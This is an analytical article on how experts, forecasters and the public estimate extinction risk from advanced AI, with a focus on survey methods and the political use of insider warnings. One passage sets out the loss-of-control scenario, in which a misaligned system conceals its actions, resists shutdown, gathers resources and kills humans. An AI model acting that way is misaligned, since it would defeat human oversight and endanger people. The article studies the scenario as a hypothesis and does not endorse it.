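# Expert and public views on extinction risk from advanced AI, and the political use of insider warnings

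## What is being asked, and of whom

Extinction risk from advanced artificial intelligence is the chance that AI systems cause the death of every human being. The underlying worry, that machines might escape human control, goes back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Estimates of the danger vary widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, long the head of AI research at Meta, puts it at effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

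The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and gave the end of the decade as the date. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

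Coxon's sentence is about what certain people believe. Many listeners take it to mean that the risk really is high, and some also take it as a reason for a particular law. These three claims need different evidence. Researchers can find out whether AI builders believe their work could kill everyone by asking them, preferably in large numbers and in private, and by watching what they do. Whether the risk is high depends on how future systems behave and how well people can contain them, and a sincere builder can be wrong about both. Whether a given law is justified depends on what it would change, what its downsides would be, and how much danger people are willing to accept.

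Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont planned to introduce legislation that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and that he said "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future. His argument also assumes that the builders are right and that a pause would reduce the danger. Sanders may have good grounds for both assumptions, but the builders' fear doesn't provide them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, points out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may still choose differently, because they weigh security against innovation differently or face different constraints. It adds that a 20% forecast gives a decision-maker little guidance unless it also indicates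 whether a particular action would change that probability.

### What the words mean

Extinction means that no human is left alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading, and of any realistic way to regain it. People could go on living in such a world, even comfortably. The paper lists irreversible civilisational collapse as another endpoint, and uses "existential catastrophe" as the term for all of these outcomes.

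"Catastrophe" is a broader category than extinction. The forecasting studies define it as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. An event just above that threshold would leave more than seven billion people alive.

In informal discussion, people combine all of this into p(doom), their own probability that AI leads to extinction or something comparable. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating it, and each figure is a personal judgement about how fast AI will advance, how hard it will be to make safe and how well governments will cope.

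The other recurring terms describe how AI could cause extinction. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which can then do that research faster, so that progress may become too fast for humans to oversee. Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend; a misaligned system has goals that conflict with those intentions.

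Most people who expect extinction think it would come through a loss of control. In their scenario, roughly, a company trains a system whose goals differ from the intended ones, perhaps because training rewarded an imperfect stand-in for what the developers wanted. The system becomes extremely capable, possibly through recursive self-improvement, and its operators connect it to computers, money and laboratories. Extra resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so the system conceals what it is doing and resists shutdown. Humans then die because the system removes them as an obstacle, for instance with an engineered virus, or because it rebuilds the world for its own purposes and leaves them nowhere to live. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described this second route to CNN and stressed that it requires no malice. The *International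 AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for losing control: AI systems able to undermine it, a tendency in those systems to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Sienicki and Sienicki note that extinction also requires intervention to fail, along with every scattered population's attempt to survive and adapt.

### Why two p(doom) figures may not be comparable

Hubinger's "over 10%", the 5% median answer in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, and the 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in September 2025 are not directly comparable, because they differ in the outcomes and time frames they cover. Hubinger was talking about human extinction within a decade. The survey question covered extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and set no end date. Amodei was asked about his p(doom), according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025),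 but he chose his own outcome, "that things go really, really badly", and gave no date. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted the phrase as including badly misused AI and threats to societal systems as well as existential risk.

Some questions are also conditional. In an early poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that AI able to do most human jobs would one day exist, and then to judge its effects. Respondents gave the worst outcome an average probability of 18%. Someone who gave that answer but thought such AI had a 50% chance of ever existing would put the unconditional risk from it at 9% (0.18 × 0.5). In a May 2022 note in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith specified both a cause and a date, putting the probability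 of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%.

| Figure | Outcome | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% (Hubinger) | Human extinction | Within a decade | None stated |
| 5% (median, 2023 survey) | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No end date | None stated |
| 25% (Amodei) | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | None stated |
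| 18% (mean, Müller and Bostrom) | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" | In the long run | AI that can do most human jobs exists |
| Over 10% (Carlsmith) | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | None |

Some comparisons are still possible. Extinction within a decade is one way for humanity to end up extinct or disempowered eventually, so a consistent person can't consider it more likely than the broader outcome. Hubinger would therefore also have to answer the survey's question with something above 10%, and a researcher who answered 5% can't put extinction within the decade above 5%. The gap between them is probably larger than "10 against 5" suggests. Amodei's 25% doesn't allow this kind of inference. If his "really, really badly" includes extinction, his estimate is compatible with an extinction risk anywhere from almost nothing to 25%.

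### Which experts

News coverage merges at least five groups under the word "experts", and they know different things.

Published machine-learning researchers are the easiest to sample, because conferences print their names. They understand how current methods work and where they fail, but most of them don't study extinction. Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly conference authors, and got 111 replies. Of those who replied, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that systems with very different final goals would share sub-goals such as self-preservation, and the loss-of-control argument depends heavily on it.

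AI safety specialists know the arguments best, and they are far more worried than academics or industry professionals. Field asked respondents to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. But the safety group had only about ten people, most of them from a single Cambridge fellowship to which Field also belonged. There is also a selection effect, since people who already fear AI are more likely to take up safety work. Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and concluded that explaining those concepts better should come first. But the same correlation would appear if people had become concerned before they read about safety.

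Staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have information that nobody else has. They work with models months before release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that much of what developers know about their products and risk assessments remains proprietary. This gives staff a real advantage in judging what the next systems can do, but less of one in judging the later steps that would lead to extinction. In the CNN story that Scripps News republished, Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of nuclear security, said that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, argued there that producing a working pathogen is a delicate process that a single wrong step can ruin. The experts in these fields mostly work outside AI companies.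 "The people building AI" also have different jobs. Hubinger and the other two Anthropic researchers who publicly backed Coxon work on safety, and an engineer whose job is to make models more capable may see things differently.

Company heads know their companies' budgets and plans, and something about how fast their rivals are moving, but they also speak for businesses. Axios reported that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise valuations and to invite regulation that would favour incumbents. If the accusation is true, it is a reason to doubt the leaders' sincerity, but it is weaker evidence about the risk itself, because a self-serving warning can still be correct.

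Superforecasters come from outside the field. They have a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually on politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament that brought them together with specialists in various existential risks. Superforecasters are good at judgement under uncertainty because they have had many forecasts scored and have learned from the errors. But nobody has a scored record on human extinction, and if it happened, no forecaster would be alive to learn from having underestimated it.

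The groups overlap (Hubinger belongs to two of them), and better information may not lead them to agree. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risk.

### From a 1972 poll to the alarm of 2026

In about 1972, the AI pioneer Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered thought the risk was negligible, and most of the rest thought it was substantial, according to Müller and Bostrom, who ran their own poll in 2012 and 2013.

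"Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion" reports a survey to which 549 people were invited and 170 responded. They came from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broad human-level ability), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI able to do most human jobs would exist by 2040. Respondents then assumed that such AI would exist and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average they gave 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The paper's abstract gives the total, 31%, as "one in three".

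The average probability given for existential catastrophe was 24% among the AGI participants and 18% among the philosophy participants, but 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers. The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 responses, so the most worried group had the most weight in the overall average, which falls to 14% if each group is weighted equally. Some sceptics refused to take part on principle, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to answer and got three more replies, too few to show how much such refusals affected the results. They said their aim was to gauge perception, not to make a well-founded prediction.

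On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Amodei), as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for neural networks. The third, LeCun, did not sign, and neither did Meta's leaders. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The list in the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes people who are not AI experts,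 such as Bill Gates, the climate writer Bill McKibben and Ted Lieu, a member of Congress.

The sentence gives no probability and proposes no policy. Someone who thought the risk was 1% could sign it in good conscience, and so could someone who opposed every AI bill then proposed. This was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that a long menu of interventions would have diluted the message, and that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. An open letter two months earlier had asked for a six-month pause in developing the largest models, and gathered more than 1,000 signatures but few from the leading labs. The 2023 statement is therefore good evidence that prominent AI developers took the possibility of extinction seriously. The Center for AI Safety went further in its press release and described the coalition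 as "establishing" extinction risk among the world's most important problems, which signatures alone can't do.

Insider warnings drew far more attention in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Coxon's post in September passed 100 million views within days, while a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He also points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's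 audience is not evidence of whether the warning is true.

Inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. To the new audience, it sounded more like Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

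## Surveys of AI researchers

In the newest survey of AI researchers, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% didn't find it plausible at all. Almost four in ten wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad.

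These answers are weak evidence of how likely respondents think extinction is. A "major risk to humanity" may fall well short of everyone dying, and calling something plausible doesn't give it a probability. The sample is also small, so the 30% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, even if Cybernews picked its respondents at random.

The main source for probability estimates is still the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2024 results were coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in January 2026, and none appear to have come out since. The latest published figures date from October 2023, eleven months after the launch of ChatGPT. They may not reflect what researchers think today, after three years of rapid progress.

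### Who takes part, and what they answer

For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. The earlier rounds covered only NeurIPS and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the team found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. The team offered each participant $50 and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.

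The survey's respondents write research papers about AI. Some work at frontier labs, but many are academics whose work has little to do with the largest models, so the survey can't substitute for a poll of "the people building AI" in Coxon's sense.

Respondents were asked about extinction twice. First, they all had to assume that machines would at some point be able to do every task without help, better and more cheaply than human workers, a capability termed "high-level machine intelligence". They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

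At the end of the survey, each respondent got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. About half gave their probability that future progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A quarter got a version that named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. The remaining quarter got the first wording with "within the next 100 years" added.

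| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 37.8% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51.4% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41.2% |

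The third row is odd because respondents who got the narrower question gave higher answers. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The inconsistency is between groups of respondents, since nobody saw both versions. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap between the two means is more than twice its standard error and the 2022 round showed the same pattern. The narrower wording probably brought a particular story to mind, which made the outcome seem more likely.

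The first row has the lowest mean, even though its question assumes that advanced AI is developed and its worst category is at least as broad as extinction, both of which should push the answers up. One likely reason is the format, since people who have to fill five boxes with numbers that add up to 100 may leave less for the last one.

Nobody knows how much of any of these figures refers to literal extinction. Grace lists this among the survey's main weaknesses. Some respondents wrote in the comments about other outcomes, and in her experience AI researchers tend to worry more about those. Paraphrasing "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as "could kill us all" therefore probably overstates what the respondents meant.

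Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version of their paper that the median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the date by which researchers forecast an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. They therefore expected it 13 years sooner without giving a higher probability to an extremely bad outcome. They may think that the danger has little to do with timing. Their 5% may also be more a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" than a calculation.

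### One set of answers, several headlines

Suppose ten researchers give the following probabilities of extinction: 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median, the midpoint of the ordered list, is 5%. The mean, the total divided by ten, is 16.3%. Four of the ten gave 10% or more, and six gave 5% or more.

Suppose ten researchers estimate the risk of extinction from AI, and their answers have a median of 5% and a mean of 16%, with four answers of 10% or more. A journalist could truthfully report any of these figures. One respondent, who answered 80%, accounts for much of the gap between the mean and the median. If that person had answered 20%, the mean would be 10.3% and the median would still be 5%. The real answers to the general question in 2023 had a similar distribution, with a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2%, and 47% of respondents answering 10% or more.

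Whether the median or the mean is more useful depends on the purpose. The median describes a typical researcher's view. The mean is a reasonable way to pool forecasts when no one can tell who is right, but a few very high estimates can raise it a lot, whether the respondents thought hard or answered carelessly.

"At least 10%" and "more than 10%" can also give different counts. In the invented group, four people gave at least 10% but only three gave more than 10%. Grace and colleagues mix up the two, once describing the 41% to 51% in their text as giving more than 10%, while labeling the same figures in their chart as 10% or higher. A good many people probably answered exactly 10%, because people like round numbers.

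The 5% is the probability that the median respondent gave, but it is often misreported as "only 5% of researchers" thinking AI could cause extinction. In the invented group, the median is also 5%, but eight out of ten people see some risk.

Another misreport is that "58% believe there is a 5% chance". The figure comes from the question about high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the survey's results page, correctly reports that 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of *at least* 5%. One respondent in ten gave 25% or more. Presenting the minimum as an estimate makes the majority sound less worried than it was.

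Other errors overstate researchers' alarm, or at least their agreement. TIME's profile *Katja Grace* says that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, but 70% of those surveyed wanted society to give it more priority, 22% about the same and 8% less.

Although a majority of the field saw at least a 5% chance of disaster, there was much less support for slowing down. Of the 675 people who said what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower one, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. A politician who cites the risk estimates in support of a pause ought to mention these answers too. Opinion may have shifted since, as the Cybernews figures suggest, but the two surveys asked different questions of different samples.

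### The objections, and Grace's replies

The most common objection is the low response rate. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued in a comment that many researchers aren't very concerned about AI risk, and that they may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Grace replies in her FAQ that the survey's 15% response rate is typical or better for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but led her to expect only about 10% for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations. A recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%.

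The survey's response rate of about 15% is no worse than that of similar surveys, but those may be unrepresentative as well. If the 85% who didn't respond were only half as likely as respondents to put a probability of 10% or more on an extremely bad outcome, the share among everyone invited would be about 22% instead of 38%. That would be a large correction, but the share would still be more than a fifth.

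Grace has better evidence on who replies. Most recipients couldn't tell from the invitation that the survey would ask about extinction, and 95% of those who began answering finished. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. Even if all of them would have answered below 5%, the share giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome would only fall from 58% to 49%. This defence is weaker for the 2022 round, where 27% of those who started didn't finish and the two direct extinction questions got only 149 and 162 answers.

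Some people refuse to take part on principle. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that such refusals might explain 10% of non-responses, though she thinks this unlikely. These people would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If they had all answered zero and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the 58% would fall to 53%.

The opposite worry is that safety campaigners were overrepresented in the survey. Grace accepts that people in the AI safety community are probably keener to take part, but only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. I see no good way to reconcile these results with the claim that campaigners produced the headline figure.

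The same result that is evidence against campaigners' influence on the survey also makes its 5% figure look less like expert judgement, because someone who has barely thought about smarter-than-human machines can only offer a first impression.

The known skews in the sample are modest and partly cancel out. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and saw more risk. Authors with over 1,000 citations responded less often, but 59% of those who did gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same share as in the whole sample. Among people with 20 or more years in their field, the share was 48%. Sarma and colleagues point to a possible bias in the other direction, since surveys of AI experts may attract people who are optimistic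 about what the field can achieve.

Critics also note that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both finance work on existential risk, paid for the research. Grace answers that such funding is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder, and that much of it went on the $50 payments, which were meant to reduce bias. Neither point rules out subtler influence, such as on the choice of questions. More reassuringly, the team registered its 2023 analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised answers, so sceptics can check the work. Grace also varied the affiliations shown on the 2022 invitations, using names and logos that included those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Response rates barely changed, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

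Grace and colleagues list several other surveys, which offer a partial check on their results. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Grace's 2016 survey, asked 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML about the same five outcomes. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, less than half of Grace's figure. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Surveys not run by AI Impacts therefore also find concern among researchers, but the level depends on who asks and how.

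Question wording distorts the results more than any of these problems. The combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about every *occupation*. Grace and colleagues can't account for the gap. They also cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by almost a factor of a million when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

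Grace doubts that her respondents were that confused. She argues that someone who means one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more chances to compare it with other unlikely events, gave similar or slightly higher numbers. These points are persuasive against the idea that 5% means 0.0001%, but less so against a smaller distortion, in which some people write 5% but would settle on 1% after more reflection. The published rounds varied the wording of the extinction question but always asked for a percentage. Giving a random half of the respondents the "1 in X" format would directly test whether the percentage format distorts their answers.

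Researchers appear much less concerned about extinction when asked to name their greatest worry about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named an out-of-control AI that threatens human existence. Malicious use was the most common of the prominent answers, at 11%. The article presents this as a corrective to media hype, but the result is compatible with Grace's survey, because a person can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about something nearer and likelier. In Grace's survey, the scenario most often rated as deserving substantial or extreme concern was false information, at 86% of respondents.

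Grace largely concedes that AI researchers can't reliably forecast extinction, and calls their numbers rough estimates. She gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. First, people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. Second, policy always involves guesses about the future, so it's better to state them openly.

The first reason is sound and describes the best use of the survey. The second applies to any guess and doesn't help a lawmaker decide how much weight to give this one. Being an expert in training neural networks doesn't make someone an expert forecaster, and superforecasters gave a far lower median of 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. The survey is good evidence of what published AI researchers believed in 2023, but on the size of the risk, it mostly shows that the people closest to the methods couldn't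 agree that it was negligible.

### Why researchers disagree

The Expert Survey mostly collects numbers without reasons, but a few of its questions suggest where respondents disagree. It summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". About 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now. Respondents also judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The only trait with a median estimate below 50% was "take actions to attain power", and the loss-of-control scenario depends heavily on it.

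Field surveyed 111 experts to look for the reasons behind their views, and found two clusters of belief. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They believe that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Experts in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Asked to rate the statement that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics averaged 2.93.

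The two camps are less distinct than this suggests. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak. Also, 43% of his respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both and evidently didn't take "overstated" to mean "negligible".

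Researchers also disagree about how fast AI could improve itself. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier labs. The wider field was also split in the 2023 survey. Respondents considered the argument that AI doing AI research would create a feedback loop, making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of 299 respondents, 53% gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct, and 47% thought it unlikely.

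### What happens when worried people fill the room

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The answers ranged from 5%, which was the median answer among conference authors in 2023, to 95%.

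The organisers warned that the sample probably leans towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated work. The attendees may also know the arguments better than most machine-learning researchers, but it is unclear from the estimates whether knowledge or selection explains the gap between the two groups. Some of the estimates also cover outcomes other than death. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

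Self-selected groups can give high risk estimates without having any expertise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University who answered a question adapted from the Expert Survey before the event began. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The wording and answer format differed slightly, and the surveys were separated by more than two years of AI progress, but the paper also cites the audience's self-selection as a possible reason for the gap. Headline figures such as 25% from "experts" or 50% from an informed audience may mostly reflect who chose to take part.

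### The same question put to language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the Expert Survey's general question, five times at each reasoning setting (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. The models should not be counted as 241 more experts who agree, because they learn from human writing, including the published surveys and the arguments about them. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Different models also share much of their training data, and their developers train them further to answer in certain ways, so close agreement would be expected whether the risk is large or small. Kauk also considers it unlikely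 that the answers reflect independent judgement. More expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, but price is a rough proxy for capability, and a more capable model may simply reproduce the worried part of the literature more faithfully.

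## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Researchers who take Grace's survey receive $50 whatever they answer, and most give a number without a reason. Organisers of a forecasting tournament, by contrast, define each outcome precisely, have participants write out and debate their reasoning, reward good forecasts, and include a comparison group with a track record.

The largest tournament on extinction so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts from several fields, and only about 30 of them specialised in AI. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to the end of humanity. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive,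 and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

### How to reward a forecast about 2100

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and teammates voted on whose comments had helped most. The winners got cash prizes, as Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

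Paying forecasters for accuracy is fairly simple when a question will soon have an answer. The institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. One common rule of this kind sets a penalty equal to the square of the error. A forecast of 30% gets a penalty of 0.09 (0.3²) if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 (0.7²) if it does. Someone who believes the chance is 30% would expect a larger penalty for giving any other number.

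Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for extinction by 2100. Few people will think harder today for $10 in 2100, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay. Even an organiser who waited until 2100 would learn little from the scores. If humanity survives, the squared-error rule gives a 3% forecast a penalty of 0.0009 and a 0.38% forecast a penalty of about 0.00001. Both penalties are tiny because both forecasters said that humanity would probably survive.

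The institute therefore turned to reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and scored better the closer these predictions were. Predicting what well-informed people will conclude should make a forecaster consider the same evidence they do. Karger's team had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions. The 500 who had to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as the 500 who were rewarded for being right, and both groups were more accurate than the 500 with no incentive.

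The tournament's headline figures are the participants' own forecasts. The participants had good reasons to think hard, but the reward covered only their predictions about other people.

### What the two groups predicted

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
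| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The tournament's figures for extinction by 2100 from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, were 6% among experts from all fields and 1% among superforecasters. These are easy to confuse with the figures for AI, and Karger gives them as the AI figures at one point in the interview.

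The AI experts' 3% is close to the 5% median in Grace's survey, which also covered disempowerment. The superforecasters' figure is much lower, but they considered AI more likely to cause extinction than any other single source, and about five times as likely to do so as nuclear war. Both groups also gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce existential risks. A lawmaker who prefers the superforecasters' number therefore can't assume that they would want AI left alone.

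Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004%. This suggests that experts do not overstate all small probabilities, a possibility Karger had considered. Natural causes have a historical record to count from, and the groups disagreed about risks that lack one. But people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is.

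The doubters argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task for an AI, that millions of people live in remote places where it would have little reason to pursue them, and that humans would fight back. The worried side replied that an AI could use many methods, including engineered viruses and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. They also expected people to hand critical systems to AI because it would run them more efficiently.

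The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about much more than when advanced AI will arrive. After the tournament, some participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without that assumption. The AI experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. The experts' median was therefore still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times without the assumption. The superforecasters' increase may partly reflect the wording of the later question, which didn't name AI as the cause, since they had already put extinction from all causes at 1%.

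Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as one of its main causes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This may have raised the experts' risk estimates. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the risks weren't real, so superforecasters as a whole may be even less worried than those who joined.

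### Four months of argument

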